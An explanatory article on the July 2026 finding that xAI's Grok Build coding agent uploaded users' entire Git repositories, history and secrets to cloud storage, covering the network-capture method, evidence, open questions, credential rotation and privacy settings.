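# The Grok Build repository uploads of 2026

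## Grok Build and the July 2026 disclosure

Grok Build is a coding agent made by xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. In July 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher cereblab, showed that the program was copying users' entire code repositories to cloud storage xAI controlled, including files the agent had never opened. xAI stopped the uploads within days, and Musk promised that the company would delete what it had collected. On July 15, xAI published the program's source code.

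### What a coding agent has to send

Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that reads and writes a project's files directly, runs commands and checks its own changes, as Engadget's *How to use SpaceXAI's Grok Build* explains. This saves programmers the time they would spend copying code between a chatbot and a text editor. Grok Build runs in the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, so many press reports call it a CLI (command-line interface). xAI's documentation page, *Grok Build*, tells users to go to the project folder, type "grok" and sign in through the browser.

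Grok Build's language model runs on xAI's servers. The program installed on the user's computer sends the user's request to the model, which returns either text or an action to take, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, such as the contents of the opened file, and the exchange continues until the task is done. Any coding agent that relies on a cloud model therefore has to send some source code off the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, makes this point, and cereblab concedes it. The July dispute was about the other data that was sent along with that code.

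The Git repository also left the machine. Git is a program that records the successive versions of a project. Each time a developer commits (saves a version), Git stores a snapshot of the files it tracks, and a repository is the project folder together with all of those snapshots. Suppose a developer commits a file with a database password in it, then deletes the password and commits again. The password is gone from the folder, but the earlier snapshot still contains it, and anyone who has the whole repository can recover it with a command or two. Git can also pack a repository and its history into a single file, called a git bundle, from which another computer can rebuild them. The repositories that cereblab caught leaving the machine were in this form.

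Git tracks only the files that a developer has added to it. Developers usually leave out the .env file on purpose. This is a short text file with the settings a program needs to run. Gergely writes in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that these files usually include database and service access tokens. Someone who obtains the tokens can often log in to the systems that accept them. Developers usually list the .env file in another file, .gitignore, so that Git ignores it, but people forget, and some teams commit .env files deliberately.

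The repositories went to xAI's bucket on Google's cloud. A bucket is a named container for files on a cloud provider's machines. The provider's customer decides who can read the files and how long they stay there. Deleting the project from a laptop does not delete the copy in the bucket.

### The product and the company

xAI released Grok Build as an early beta on May 14, 2026. It was the company's first coding agent and an attempt to catch up with Anthropic's Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). At first only subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, a plan at $300 a month, could install it, as Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build* reported. Access then widened quickly. Build Fast with AI, a tutorial site and not a strong source, gives May 25 as the day when xAI opened the tool to all SuperGrok and X Premium+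 subscribers. By July there was a free allowance too: one of cereblab's test sessions ended with a notice that the free usage limit had run out.

Days before the disclosure, xAI released Grok 4.5. Gergely put its coding ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, at a cost 60 to 70 percent lower, and noted that the easiest way to use it was through Grok Build, which many developers did. Because of this timing, the uploads probably affected more people than they would have in May, though xAI has not said how many. The requests that cereblab captured list grok-4.5 as the model.

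TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* says the tool and the model launched together, but they launched nearly two months apart. The error matters a little because it makes the period in which uploads could have happened look much shorter. Nobody outside xAI has established when the uploads began.

The company's name changed more than once during these months. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 (Çelebi, 2026, *xAI launches Grok Build coding agent for developers*). By May 7, TestingCatalog's *SpaceXAI prepares Grok Build desktop app to rival OpenAI Codex* (2026) described xAI as "recently rebranded as SpaceXAI", yet the launch post a week later came from the @xai account and Bloomberg used the old name. The July statements came from @SpaceXAI. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, the company goes by SpaceXAI, but its account is still xai-org. Some reporters wrote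 "SpaceX" when they meant xAI.

### The "local-first" claim

Several writers have reported that xAI advertised Grok Build as "local-first", a loose term for software that does its work on the user's machine. If the company promised that code would stay there, the uploads violated that promise as well as users' expectations. There is less evidence of such a promise than the coverage suggests.

The strongest wording comes from TNW, which reported that xAI had marketed the tool with the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session". TNW gives no source for the quotation. The claim could not have been literally true at any time since the launch, because the agent has to send the model whatever files it opens. A milder version was circulating by late spring. *Grok Build* (2026), a third-party review, attributed the term to xAI's launch materials and took it to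 mean that xAI receives only the snippets the model needs, not the full code, and that secrets and ignored files are not sent by default. The review added that someone should check this with an audit of network traffic, which is roughly what cereblab later did.

xAI's own words from the period are much blander. The copy of its documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) archived on June 28, two weeks before the disclosure, opens by describing "a powerful and extensible coding agent". An undated copy of the same page, xAI's *Grok Build*, has the same opening and goes straight on to installation. In the launch post on X, which the third-party review reproduces, xAI offered an early beta and undertook to improve the model and the product from users' feedback, with nothing about where their code would go.

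The term "local-first" does appear in a statement xAI issued on July 15, after the uploads had become public. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes the company as saying users could run Grok Build "fully open-sourced and local-first with your own inference". Inference means running the model, so the statement applies to people who connect the published code to their own model, not to those who use the ordinary product with xAI's model. A sales page or demonstration in May may have made a broader claim. Until someone produces one, it is safer to say that developers read in several places that their code would stay local, and that it is unproven that the claim came from xAI.

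### Publication and the first four days

Little is public about cereblab beyond the name and a self-description, "Independent AI Safety Checker". The analysis is mostly in the first person singular and reads as one person's work, though The Register and The Verge wrote of "researchers". cereblab published it as a gist, a simple GitHub page for sharing notes and code. cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build on a Mac, recorded only their own traffic, used invented passwords, and included the commands so that others could repeat the captures. The gist also lists claims the tests did not prove, the first of which is that xAI trained models on the code.

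Sources disagree on the day of publication. The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* gives Saturday, which was July 11. TNW gives July 12, as does The Register in a passage that Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes. The Verge's *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* gives Monday, July 13. The gist itself dates the tests only to "July 2026", and its earliest dated reader comments are from July 13.

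Monday seems the least likely publication date for cereblab's analysis. xAI later said it had turned off default retention from July 12 in response to feedback. If that feedback was about cereblab's analysis, the analysis was already public by then. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* also places the report "over the weekend". The Verge may have used the date of cereblab's follow-up tests, which took place on Monday.

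| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 or 12, probably | cereblab publishes the analysis |
| July 12 | Day from which, by its own later account, xAI disabled default retention for all Grok Build users |
| July 13 | cereblab retests the same version six times and sees no repository uploads; xAI responds on X; Musk promises deletion of all data uploaded so far |
| July 14 | cereblab adds an update to the gist; Axios reports the story; Musk commits to releasing the source code |
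| July 15 | xAI publishes the source code and states that it is deleting the coding data it had retained |

It is unknown whether cereblab warned xAI privately before publishing, as security researchers often do to give a company time to fix a fault. The gist contains no record of any contact with xAI, and neither The Hacker News nor Axios mentions any.

The story spread first among developers. According to Gergely, the write-up went viral and programmers began posting their own checks on X. One of them, Peter Dedene, found that xAI's servers were returning the new setting that disabled uploads for his account too, so the change was not limited to cereblab's machine. Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, traced the upload code through later versions of the program. Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, posted a remark that played on Musk's habit of calling things "concerning"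 and alluded to the open source code of Codex, OpenAI's own agent. Musk replied within hours that xAI would open its code too. Gergely thinks Altman's remark influenced Musk, which the order of events makes plausible, though Musk had enough other reasons to open the code.

xAI, for its part, answered on X and issued no security advisory, the formal notice with which software makers usually tell customers about a fault. A developer who did not follow the company's posts, or the news, could easily have missed the whole affair.

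Most of the press coverage relies on the same captures. The Register reported cereblab's findings, and The Verge credited both The Register and cereblab but added no technical test. On July 14, Axios told a general business readership that Grok Build had uploaded about 26,000 times more data than the task needed, where cereblab had written 27,800. Both figures describe the same session, in which 5.10 GiB went to storage and 192 KB to the model. cereblab divided the exact byte counts, and Axios seems to have divided the rounded figures as ordinary gigabytes and kilobytes.

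Two Grok Build users told The Stack that they had checked their logs and found what they believed were private repositories being sent from their machines. Their accounts are some evidence that the behaviour was not limited to cereblab's set-up, but they rest on the users' own reading of their logs. The OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories*, a July 13 entry in its AI incident database, is weaker evidence than the OECD's name suggests, because an AI system wrote the summary and the OECD states that the database does not represent its official views.

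## How the network test showed that whole repositories were uploaded

cereblab's evidence is a record of what version 0.2.93 of Grok Build sent over the network, how large each request was, and whether the servers accepted it. Getting such a record takes some preparation, because the program encrypts its traffic.

### Reading the encrypted traffic

HTTPS encrypts the data that a program exchanges with a server, so an onlooker on the network can see roughly where the data is going and how much there is, but not its content. An intercepting proxy can read the content because it sits between the program and the server, decrypts what each side sends, and encrypts it again before passing it on. Before a program sends data, it checks the server's certificate, a signed file that confirms who runs the server, so the proxy works only if the user's computer trusts certificates that the proxy has made.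 The computer's owner can set this up.

cereblab did this with mitmproxy, a free proxy program, on a Mac with an Apple processor. One command added the proxy's certificate to the Mac's trusted list. Two settings on the command line then sent Grok Build's traffic through the proxy and told the program to accept its certificate. Some programs accept only certificates that their makers have chosen in advance, a defence called pinning. Grok Build had no such defence against the proxy, so cereblab could read the requests in full.

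A small add-on to the proxy logged each request's address, size in bytes and the status code the server returned. It also saved the data inside requests to xAI's servers, known as the request bodies. A status code of 200 means the server accepted the request, and a code in the 400s means it did not. The codes could therefore show whether an upload succeeded, while a folder of files waiting on the laptop would show only that the program was preparing to send something.

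To recognise particular files in the traffic, cereblab planted unique strings, called canaries, in them. One was a fake database password, CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS. If that string appears in a captured request, the request contains the file's text and not just its name.

cereblab signed in as an ordinary consumer, on the free allowance at first and later with a SuperGrok subscription. The write-up also gives the program's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from every byte of the file, so that other people can check whether they have the same program. A commenter called wetlink had an identical copy on another Mac.

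### From the project folder to the bucket

Grok Build sent data to xAI mainly over two channels, both of which went through the same xAI server. The model channel, at /v1/responses, carried the conversation and the files the agent had opened. The storage channel, at /v1/storage, carried repositories and session archives, which include the contents of files the agent read.

Three kinds of evidence show how a repository moved along the storage channel: the captured requests, files that cereblab copied from the disk during a run, and readable text inside the program. The text includes messages such as "collecting workspace files" and the name of a component, xai-data-collector, which has parts for queueing and storing data. Such text is weak evidence on its own, since programs often contain code that never runs, but here it fits what cereblab saw leaving the machine.

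The program first packed the project. In two of cereblab's tests, it produced a git bundle. The name of a compressed archive, after_codebase.tar.gz, also appears in the program's text, and wetlink's logs contain 339 entries for adding such archives, from four repositories, to the upload queue. Each turn had "before" and "after" versions of the archive, so the program apparently took a snapshot of the project before and after each exchange with the agent. cereblab does not explain when the program made a bundle and when it made an archive, a difference that matters for files that Git does not track.

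The program then queued the packed files in a folder on the user's machine, ~/.grok/upload_queue. cereblab copied some of them before the program could delete them. Snapshots of about 3 GB could accumulate with every turn, and cereblab found that the folder could reach tens of gigabytes and fill the disk.

The queue probably predates the disclosure by at least a month. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 0.2.28* (2026) records that the June 13 release, which had no changes users would notice, added a setting called GROK_WORKSPACE_UPLOAD_QUEUE_ENABLED. The name shows that xAI was working on an upload queue for workspaces by then, but not that Grok Build was already uploading whole repositories.

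The queued files included a manifest, which is a list of the files in the project. An accompanying metadata file gave individual files an address in the bucket, built from each file's hash. Identical files have the same hash, so a system that names files this way can avoid storing the same content twice. The log of the largest test also contains a request to an address ending in "batch_exists", which cereblab interprets as a check for content that the server already had.

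The way the data travelled depended on the size of the repository. cereblab tried four sizes, starting a new session each time.

| Repository | How the data left the machine | Log kept |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request of about 50 MB | No |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of requests of about 7.5 MB | No |
| About 3 GB | Parts of 50 MB, sent directly to Google's storage servers | No |
| About 12 GB | Requests of about 75 MB, sent through xAI's server | Yes |

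cereblab filled these repositories with data that was meant to be incompressible, so it is a little odd that 64 MB left as 50 MB. There is no explanation in the write-up, and with the log gone nobody can look into it.

The evidence that the bucket was grok-code-session-traces is firmer. The name appears in the program and in the destinations listed in the saved metadata file. cereblab also saw it in the addresses of the direct uploads to Google during the 3 GB test, but a later run overwrote that log. The proxy could follow most of the data only as far as xAI's server, so the last step into the bucket is partly an inference, but a safe one because the program had written the bucket's address next to each file.

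### The prompt that asked for "OK"

A manifest does not prove that the files on it were sent. In an early run on a real project called cereblab_api, the manifest listed a file that cereblab had planted and never asked Grok Build to open. The account then hit its usage limit, and the files' contents did not leave the machine.

cereblab upgraded to SuperGrok and tried the project again. The planted file, never_read_canary.txt, contained the string CANARY-XR47P2-NEVERREAD-UNIQUE. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files." A model can do that without seeing any of the project.

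Grok Build nevertheless sent a 152,102-byte request over the storage channel, and the server returned 200, the HTTP code for success. The request contained a git bundle. cereblab saved the bundle and ran "git clone", the standard command for copying a repository, on it. This rebuilt the project with 47 files and a history of 4 commits. The files included the planted one, with its string intact.

The file text recovered from the bundle is the best evidence in the affair because it leaves little room for other explanations. Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved*, a vendor's blog post, goes through these alternatives. A list of file names or hashes would not have contained the file's text. The bundle also could not have been a temporary copy that never left the laptop, because cereblab took it from a network request that the server had accepted.

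Penligent also lists the string's absence from the model channel as part of the same sequence, but in cereblab's account that observation comes from a separate control run with a different unread file and an almost identical prompt. The upload is proved either way, but judging how the model behaved requires the control run.

cereblab repeated the bundle test on an unrelated project, cereblab_auth, with a different canary. This time the request was 31,743 bytes. The server accepted it, and cloning the bundle recovered the new canary from a file the agent had not read. So the result did not depend on some peculiarity of the first project. Both projects were still on one person's machine, and wetlink's logs are useful as a check for that reason, though they record archives entering the queue and not reaching xAI.

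A bundle contains the versions that can be reached from the references packed into it, such as the names of branches (parallel lines of work in one repository). cereblab calls the recovered history full and gives the number of commits, but does not list the references, so it is unclear whether Grok Build would have taken every branch of a more complicated project, or the changes a developer had set aside in Git's "stash".

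### The 12 GB repository

The two bundles came to less than 200 KB together, so they did not show whether xAI's servers would accept a large codebase. The test with the 12 GB repository was meant to settle that. The repository consisted of random files that the agent had never read.

The log contains 83 accepted requests on the storage channel. One was the check for existing content, 9 were small uploads, and 73 were chunks of almost identical size, between 75,014,811 and 75,014,871 bytes. Those 73 chunks total 5,476,083,317 bytes, or 5.10 gibibytes (GiB), the unit cereblab uses. One GiB is 1,073,741,824 bytes. The other ten requests total about 145,000 bytes.

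In the same session the model channel carried 196,705 bytes in five requests. Dividing one total by the other gives

5,476,083,317 ÷ 196,705 ≈ 27,839,

which cereblab rounds to 27,800. The lower figure in Axios, about 26,000, follows from the rounded amounts read as decimal units: 5,100,000,000 ÷ 192,000 is about 26,560. A gibibyte is 7.4 percent larger than a decimal gigabyte, while cereblab's kilobyte of 1,024 bytes is only 2.4 percent larger than a decimal one. Ignoring the difference therefore shrinks the storage figure more than the model figure, and the ratio falls by almost 5 percent.

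The ratio is good evidence that the upload was separate from the model's work. Random data can't be compressed from 5 GiB to 192 KB, so the model cannot have read those files and passed them on. But the ratio is a poor measure of how excessive the collection was, because it depends on how large a test repository cereblab chose to make. If all 12 GB had gone through, the ratio would have been above 60,000, while the bundle from cereblab_api was smaller than the model traffic in the 12 GB session. Most users' ratios would have been far below the one in the headlines, even if their whole repositories were uploaded.

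Axios also wrote that the coding task required just 192 kilobytes, but the test involved hardly any coding. The server rejected one model request with code 402 (payment required) and three with code 429 (too many requests) because the free allowance had run out. If the five requests in cereblab's count include these four, as seems likely, the model replied at most once.

The uploads continued after xAI's server began rejecting the model requests with 429 responses. Of the 83 accepted storage requests, 76 came at or after the first 429.

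This seems to conflict with cereblab's account of the early run on cereblab_api, in which the usage limit prevented the contents from being uploaded. Cereblab does not discuss the discrepancy. Perhaps an upload could start only after the server had accepted a model request, and then continued by itself.

cereblab stopped the 12 GB capture while chunks were still leaving, so the result is a minimum of 5.10 GiB. Whether the entire repository would have arrived is unknown. Penligent warns for this reason against saying that xAI stored a complete 12 GB repository. The log also records the sizes of the chunks and not what was in them. It is hard to think what else could have produced 5 GiB of traffic in that session, especially as cereblab saw the volume rise with the size of the repository, but the proof that specific files left the machine comes from the two small bundles.

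cereblab did not keep the prompt used in the 12 GB session either. For once this hardly matters. Whatever the prompt was, 192 KB is too little for the agent to have read the files in bulk.

### Why the instruction made no difference

In the "OK" test, the user told Grok not to open any files, but Grok Build uploaded the whole repository. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an audit on a machine-run website, argues that the capture shows an upload on a channel separate from the model's. It does not show what the model did, so it cannot establish that the model disobeyed the user.

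The user's instruction went to the model, which could open a file only by sending the program a request. The program packed the repository with its own code, which needed no request from the model and ran regardless of what the user typed.

The control run suggests that the model followed the instruction not to read files. cereblab planted a file called untouched_secret.txt and again told the model to reply "OK" without reading any files. The file's canary did not appear in any captured request on the model channel, where the file's contents should have shown up if the agent had opened it.

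Two other observations support this conclusion. The uploads continued when the model was unavailable, and they later stopped when xAI changed a server flag, a setting that its servers send to the installed program. The program's version had not changed, and cereblab did not need a better prompt to stop the uploads.

A developer could have kept the repository on the laptop only by controlling the program's own uploads or its network connection. A more strongly worded instruction to the agent would not have prevented the upload, and neither would carefully choosing which files the agent could open.

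Somebody at xAI had written a component to collect repositories, and it was active by default for an ordinary consumer login. This differs from a model ignoring an instruction, which may result from an unintended fault in its training. Penligent infers from the component's names and the bucket addresses that the collection was intentional, which seems right, but the purpose remains uncertain. Gergely suspects that a few engineers wanted to make debugging easier, but notes that Git history could also be useful for training a model. The captures don't show which purpose xAI had in mind.

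### What the captures leave open

cereblab did not show that xAI trained a model on anyone's code. A proxy on the user's laptop records data on its way out and the server's reply. It cannot record what the company does afterwards. For the same reason, as The Hacker News points out, the analysis contains no claim that xAI's staff read the code. It gives no storage period either, and Axios counted that among the open questions after the story broke, along with which versions of Grok Build had uploaded repositories.

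cereblab also tested only one version of the program, on one Mac, with a consumer login. Large uploads succeeded on the free allowance and the bundle uploads succeeded on SuperGrok, so paying for a subscription did not prevent them. cereblab found no setting that stopped the uploads, but it did not try every combination of account and configuration and does not claim that no such setting existed.

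Before publishing this account, cereblab had concluded that archives of large repositories failed to upload and that the program then deleted them locally. It based this on nettop, a Mac tool that shows network traffic by process, which showed less than 1 MB for Grok Build. The reading missed most of the traffic because a separate background process handled uploads and some of the data went directly to Google's addresses without passing through xAI's server. cereblab withdrew the conclusion once the proxy had captured the requests.

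Someone who checked their own machine in July by watching only the main Grok process, or only connections to xAI, could easily have made the same mistake and concluded that nothing was wrong. Watching the queue folder would not have shown whether an upload had succeeded, because the program emptied the queue both when an upload succeeded and when it gave up. cereblab disowns an earlier draft that treated the emptying queue as evidence of an upload.

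cereblab kept no logs for the three smaller sizes in the sweep, so the claim that the volume rose with the size of the repository depends partly on one person's memory. This weakness does not affect the central finding. cereblab planned to repeat those runs once the usage limit reset, but by July 13 xAI had switched the uploads off. Other people can still follow cereblab's method, but they can no longer expect the same result. The saved files are therefore more important, especially the two bundles, for which cereblab published hashes.

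### Ignored and untracked files

Many developers worried most about untracked files, which they had kept out of Git, often by listing them in .gitignore. These often include a .env file with working passwords, so it matters considerably whether Grok Build uploaded only the repository or everything in the folder.

cereblab makes no claim about ignored files. The .env file in the tests was one that Git tracked, and cereblab writes that the ignored case went untested. Later accounts are more definite, and they contradict each other. The Hacker News reported that a file which was ignored and never committed stayed out of the bundle. Noqta's *xAI's Grok Build Caught Silently Uploading Entire Code Repositories to the Cloud* (2026) included untracked files among the things uploaded. Its stated source is The Hacker News, whose article does not support this. Gergely wrote that the program took "every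 last file it could find" in the local folder, shortly after quoting cereblab's narrower wording, "every tracked file's content plus git history". Willison (2026) referred more loosely to code that "used to upload everything to Google Cloud".

The Hacker News is almost certainly right about git bundles, whether or not anyone ran the test. Penligent, citing Git's documentation, explains that a bundle contains material already stored in the repository's history, not the working folder itself. It normally leaves out files that were never committed, along with the repository's local configuration and its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. A file that a developer committed once and later set Git to ignore is still included, because it remains in the history.

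Compressed archives, however, can contain any file on the disk, whether or not Git tracks it, and the program's message about "collecting workspace files" is consistent with packing the folder itself. One of wetlink's log entries lists a user's entire home directory as the repository to be uploaded. Few people keep their whole home directory in Git, so if Grok Build packed that folder, it may well have included untracked files. But the entry shows only that the archive was queued, and wetlink did not report unpacking any archive.

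cereblab's own numbers contain a small puzzle that may be related. The write-up describes cereblab_api as a codebase of 298 files in the run that produced the manifest, but the bundle from the later run had 47. The larger number might include untracked files, such as libraries that the developer had installed in the folder. The project may also have changed between the runs, or cereblab may have counted differently. If the manifest did list untracked files, it would suggest that the program meant to collect them, although their contents did not leave the machine in that run.

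Keeping a file out of Git protected it only partially. Gridinsoft's *Grok Build Repository Upload*, from another vendor's blog, notes that a file the agent read could still be sent with a model request, whether or not it belonged in the bundle. An ignored .env file could therefore have reached xAI if the agent opened it to find out why a program would not start.

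## Passwords, deleted secrets and home folders in the uploads

Coding agents routinely open .env files because the settings in them often explain why a program fails. cereblab found that Grok Build opened any file that seemed relevant to the task. To test what happened to the contents, cereblab put an invented database password and an invented API key in a project. An API key is a string that a program sends to an online service to prove whose account it is using.

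After the agent read the file, it sent both secrets, unredacted, in a 48,070-byte request on the model channel. cereblab also found the canaries from the project's source files and README in the captured requests.

Grok Build could have replaced each password with a placeholder before sending a file, which is called redaction. The model can usually fix the code around a password without the real value.

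The same secrets were in the session archive, a 16 KB compressed file that cereblab copied from the upload queue on disk and unpacked. This is the more serious half of the finding, because a company can discard a model request after processing it, whereas the archive was made for storage. cereblab's summary slightly overstates the evidence that the archive arrived, because the log cited for the server's acceptance comes from another session, the one with the 12 GB repository. No storage request failed in that session, so this archive very probably arrived too, but The Hacker News describes it more exactly as "bound for storage".

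In the control run, the unread file's canary did not appear in the model channel, but cereblab could not unpack the codebase upload to check for it there. Because the bundles included unread files, stopping the agent from reading a tracked .env file would have kept its passwords out of the conversation, but they would still have been in the bundle.

cereblab's fake secrets did not look much like real ones. Software that searches for secrets usually looks for known formats, such as keys that begin with "sk-", or for long strings of random characters. CANARY7F3A9-DBPASS is neither, and cereblab concedes that Grok Build might have had a filter that would have caught a genuine key. Still, the values stood next to the names API_KEY and DB_PASSWORD, which would have been enough for a fairly simple filter.

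A filter on the conversation would not have removed secrets from the bundle. Git identifies every version of a file by a hash of its contents, and every commit by a hash that depends on those files and on the commits before it. To blank out one old password, Grok Build would have had to rewrite the commit that introduced it and all later commits before packing the repository, and nothing in the captures suggests that it did.

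The .env files were sent over an encrypted connection, but the encryption ended at xAI's server, so xAI received passwords it could read. Gergely's complaint that the files went out "unencrypted" is accurate only in that sense. Gergely also suggests that the stored copies were "likely unencrypted", but this is a guess.

### Passwords that remain in Git history

A developer could also send a password that was no longer in the project's current files. Suppose someone builds a small web shop in three commits and keeps the database settings in config.py.

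| Commit | What the developer does | The password line in config.py |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the database settings | DB_PASSWORD = "tulip-4471" |
| 2 | Moves the password to a .env file that Git ignores | DB_PASSWORD = os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"] |
| 3 | Adds a payment page | Same as in commit 2 |

After the third commit, config.py contains only an instruction to fetch the password from the program's settings. The .env file has the password, but Git has never tracked that file, so a bundle leaves it out. The developer has followed the usual advice and could reasonably think the repository no longer contains the password.

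The bundle contains all three commits, however. Anyone who has cloned it can run "git log -p" to print what changed in each commit. Under commit 2, Git prints the line that the developer removed, with a minus sign in front of it:

`-DB_PASSWORD = "tulip-4471"`

The commit meant to remove the password is one of the easiest places to find it. The password still works because the developer moved it to another file without changing it on the database server.

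None of cereblab's published tests used a deleted secret, and the canaries recovered from the bundles were in files that still existed. But Git ordinarily keeps deleted content in its history, so it is safe to infer that a password committed and later deleted would have been uploaded too. To prevent this, the developer would have had to rewrite the old commits before the upload. Rewriting them afterwards removes the password from the developer's copy but not from the copy in the bucket.

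A company's repository history can go back years and include secrets committed by people who have since left. A developer who briefly tried Grok Build may never have seen them. Gridinsoft therefore advises users to check old release branches and tags (names attached to particular commits, usually released versions) as well as the current code. The program may not have uploaded all of these, since cereblab did not establish which branches went into a bundle, but affected users have no better way to decide what to check.

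### Sessions started in the home folder

A new terminal window usually opens in the user's home folder, which contains personal documents, photos and the settings of many programs. Someone who typed "grok" there before moving to the project's folder started the agent on the home folder.

Willison quotes a user who did so and reported seeing Grok Build upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to other computers, often a company's servers, without typing a password. A password manager's database is normally encrypted with a master password, so a copy does not immediately reveal the passwords inside. But whoever has the copy can keep guessing the master password without being locked out.

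Willison gives this as one user's account, with no log or network capture to support it. It fits what others found about the program, though "everything" is probably too strong. The server settings that cereblab captured included a limit of 1 GiB per uploaded file, which may have excluded long videos. Uploading a 200 GB home folder at 20 megabits a second also takes about 22 hours, so a short session would have sent only part of it. A partial upload could still have included the user's SSH keys, since they are tiny files and nobody knows in what order the program sent things.

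The better-documented case is wetlink's local log, which lists 339 archives queued for upload from four repositories. For one session, it lists the user's whole home directory as the repository. Each turn with the agent produced two archives, so the log covers roughly 170 turns, and many of the archives must have been near-copies of one another. The log does not show whether any of them reached xAI.

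At least some data from the ordinary repositories probably reached xAI, since cereblab watched the same version of the program send such data successfully. It is less certain that the home folder arrived, because an archive of that size takes longer to make and send, and cereblab had found that the queue could fill the disk. wetlink's log is good evidence that Grok Build would treat a home folder as a repository and try to upload it, but not that the private files in that folder reached xAI.

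The two users who described their logs to The Stack may likewise have seen archives waiting in a queue.

### Which credentials to replace

Security engineers call the remedy "rotation". The user creates a new key or password, updates every program that uses the old one, and then cancels the old one. The last step matters most because the old key or password still works until it is cancelled.

The Hacker News advised users to rotate any credential that Grok could have sent, including any that the agent had read or that appeared in a tracked file or the Git history, even if since deleted. An ignored .env file is exempt only if the agent never opened it and the session began in an ordinary project folder. After a session in the home folder, it is sensible to assume that any key stored there may have been sent.

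Gridinsoft suggests that users first write down their version of Grok Build, the approximate times of their sessions and the folder they started it in, and keep the local logs. It then suggests searching each repository they used, including its history. Besides passwords, its list of things to look for includes tokens used to publish software packages, keys used to sign software and account files that let one program log in to another. The checklist is addressed to people who used version 0.2.93, which cereblab tested. Users of earlier versions also have reason to check, because Axios reported that nobody knew which versions had uploaded repositories.

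The most urgent keys to replace are those to a company's cloud account or customer database. An expired token doesn't need replacing, and a password for a test database that only the developer's laptop can reach is of no use to a stranger. If a password manager's database was uploaded, changing the master password doesn't protect the uploaded copy, which still opens with the old one. The user has to change the passwords stored inside, beginning with email and banking.

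Musk's promise that xAI would delete the data does not remove the need for any of this, as Axios noted when it reported the promise. If somebody copied a key out of the bucket before the deletion, the copy would work as well as the original.

An earlier leak at xAI illustrates this. In 2025, a staff member's code repository on GitHub exposed one of the company's API keys, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, told xAI that the key could be used "with the identity of the user", and found that it gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained language models. A stranger was presumably much less likely to find a key in the Grok Build bucket, which xAI controlled, than in that GitHub repository, but the remedy is the same in both cases.

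Rotating a key also means the user need not trust xAI, because once the old key is cancelled, it hardly matters whether a copy survives. Source code, customer records and family photos cannot be cancelled, so the user depends entirely on what xAI did with them.

### Whether anyone misused the uploads

No public report has documented anyone using a password or key taken from the Grok Build uploads. The closest is a comment under cereblab's gist that describes leaked keys and SSH passwords, private research published by others, and a MacBook that would no longer start. The commenter, who also blames Microsoft, had been documenting events since about May 18, four days after Grok Build's release. The comment includes no logs or other evidence linking these problems to Grok Build, though the commenter was asking for help assembling some.

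A separate, later exposure of private data from Grok Build involved apps that people had published themselves, and reading them did not require access to the July bucket. According to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data* (2026), the security firm Claroc reported on November 10, 2026, that 35,578 web apps built with Grok opened without a sign-in. Some apps contained hospital records, and one had 18 users' accounts with readable passwords. KIberblick's *Grok Build: Zehntausende Apps ohne Login offen* (2026), a German report on the same research, traces the problem to the sharing menu, where "Anyone with the link" was already selected in the account Claroc used.

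The absence of known misuse is only weak evidence that none occurred. Someone who logs in with a stolen key looks like the key's owner, and an owner who does notice may not know where the key leaked. Records of who opened files in the bucket would help most, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Axios listed whether anyone had accessed the data as an unanswered question.

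## Which privacy settings stopped the uploads and which did not

In early July 2026, Grok Build users could try several settings to keep a repository off xAI's servers. The one most people would have tried, "Improve the model", did not stop the upload. A line in a configuration file probably would have stopped it, but xAI's public settings page did not mention that line.

The settings are easy to confuse because they concern four different questions: whether the agent may open a file, whether data leaves the user's machine, whether xAI keeps the data it receives, and whether xAI trains models on it. The last two matter only if data leaves the machine. If it does, each question needs a separate answer, because code can leave even if the agent never opened it, and xAI can keep code that it has promised not to train on.

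| Control | Can the agent open the file? | Does data leave the machine? | Does xAI keep it? | Does xAI train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" off | Yes | Yes, the whole repository (cereblab's capture) | The server accepted it; storage period unknown | No, by company policy; untested |
| /privacy, opted out | Yes | Yes (cereblab's test, probably after repository uploads had stopped) | No, according to xAI; untested | No, according to xAI; untested |
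| Zero data retention | Yes | Model requests do, according to xAI; repository uploads untested | No, according to xAI; untested | No, if xAI keeps nothing |
| Rule denying a file | No, according to xAI | Not through the blocked tool; a committed copy could still leave in a git bundle (inferred) | No effect on what still leaves | No effect on what still leaves |
| disable_codebase_upload = true | Yes | Repository no (wetlink's logs); opened files yes | No effect on what still leaves | No effect on what still leaves |
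| Telemetry and trace_upload off | Yes | Session archive no (wetlink's logs); opened files yes | No effect on what still leaves | No effect on what still leaves |

### The "Improve the model" toggle

This toggle is in the data settings on grok.com. According to cereblab, opting out applies only to future data, and Grok's Private Chat mode opts the user out automatically.

cereblab had switched the toggle off before the run that produced the first git bundle. The repository with the unread file therefore came from an account that had opted out of training. xAI's server also continued to send the program settings that included trace_upload_enabled: true and upload_enabled: true. Whatever the toggle changed on xAI's side, it did not change the instruction to upload.

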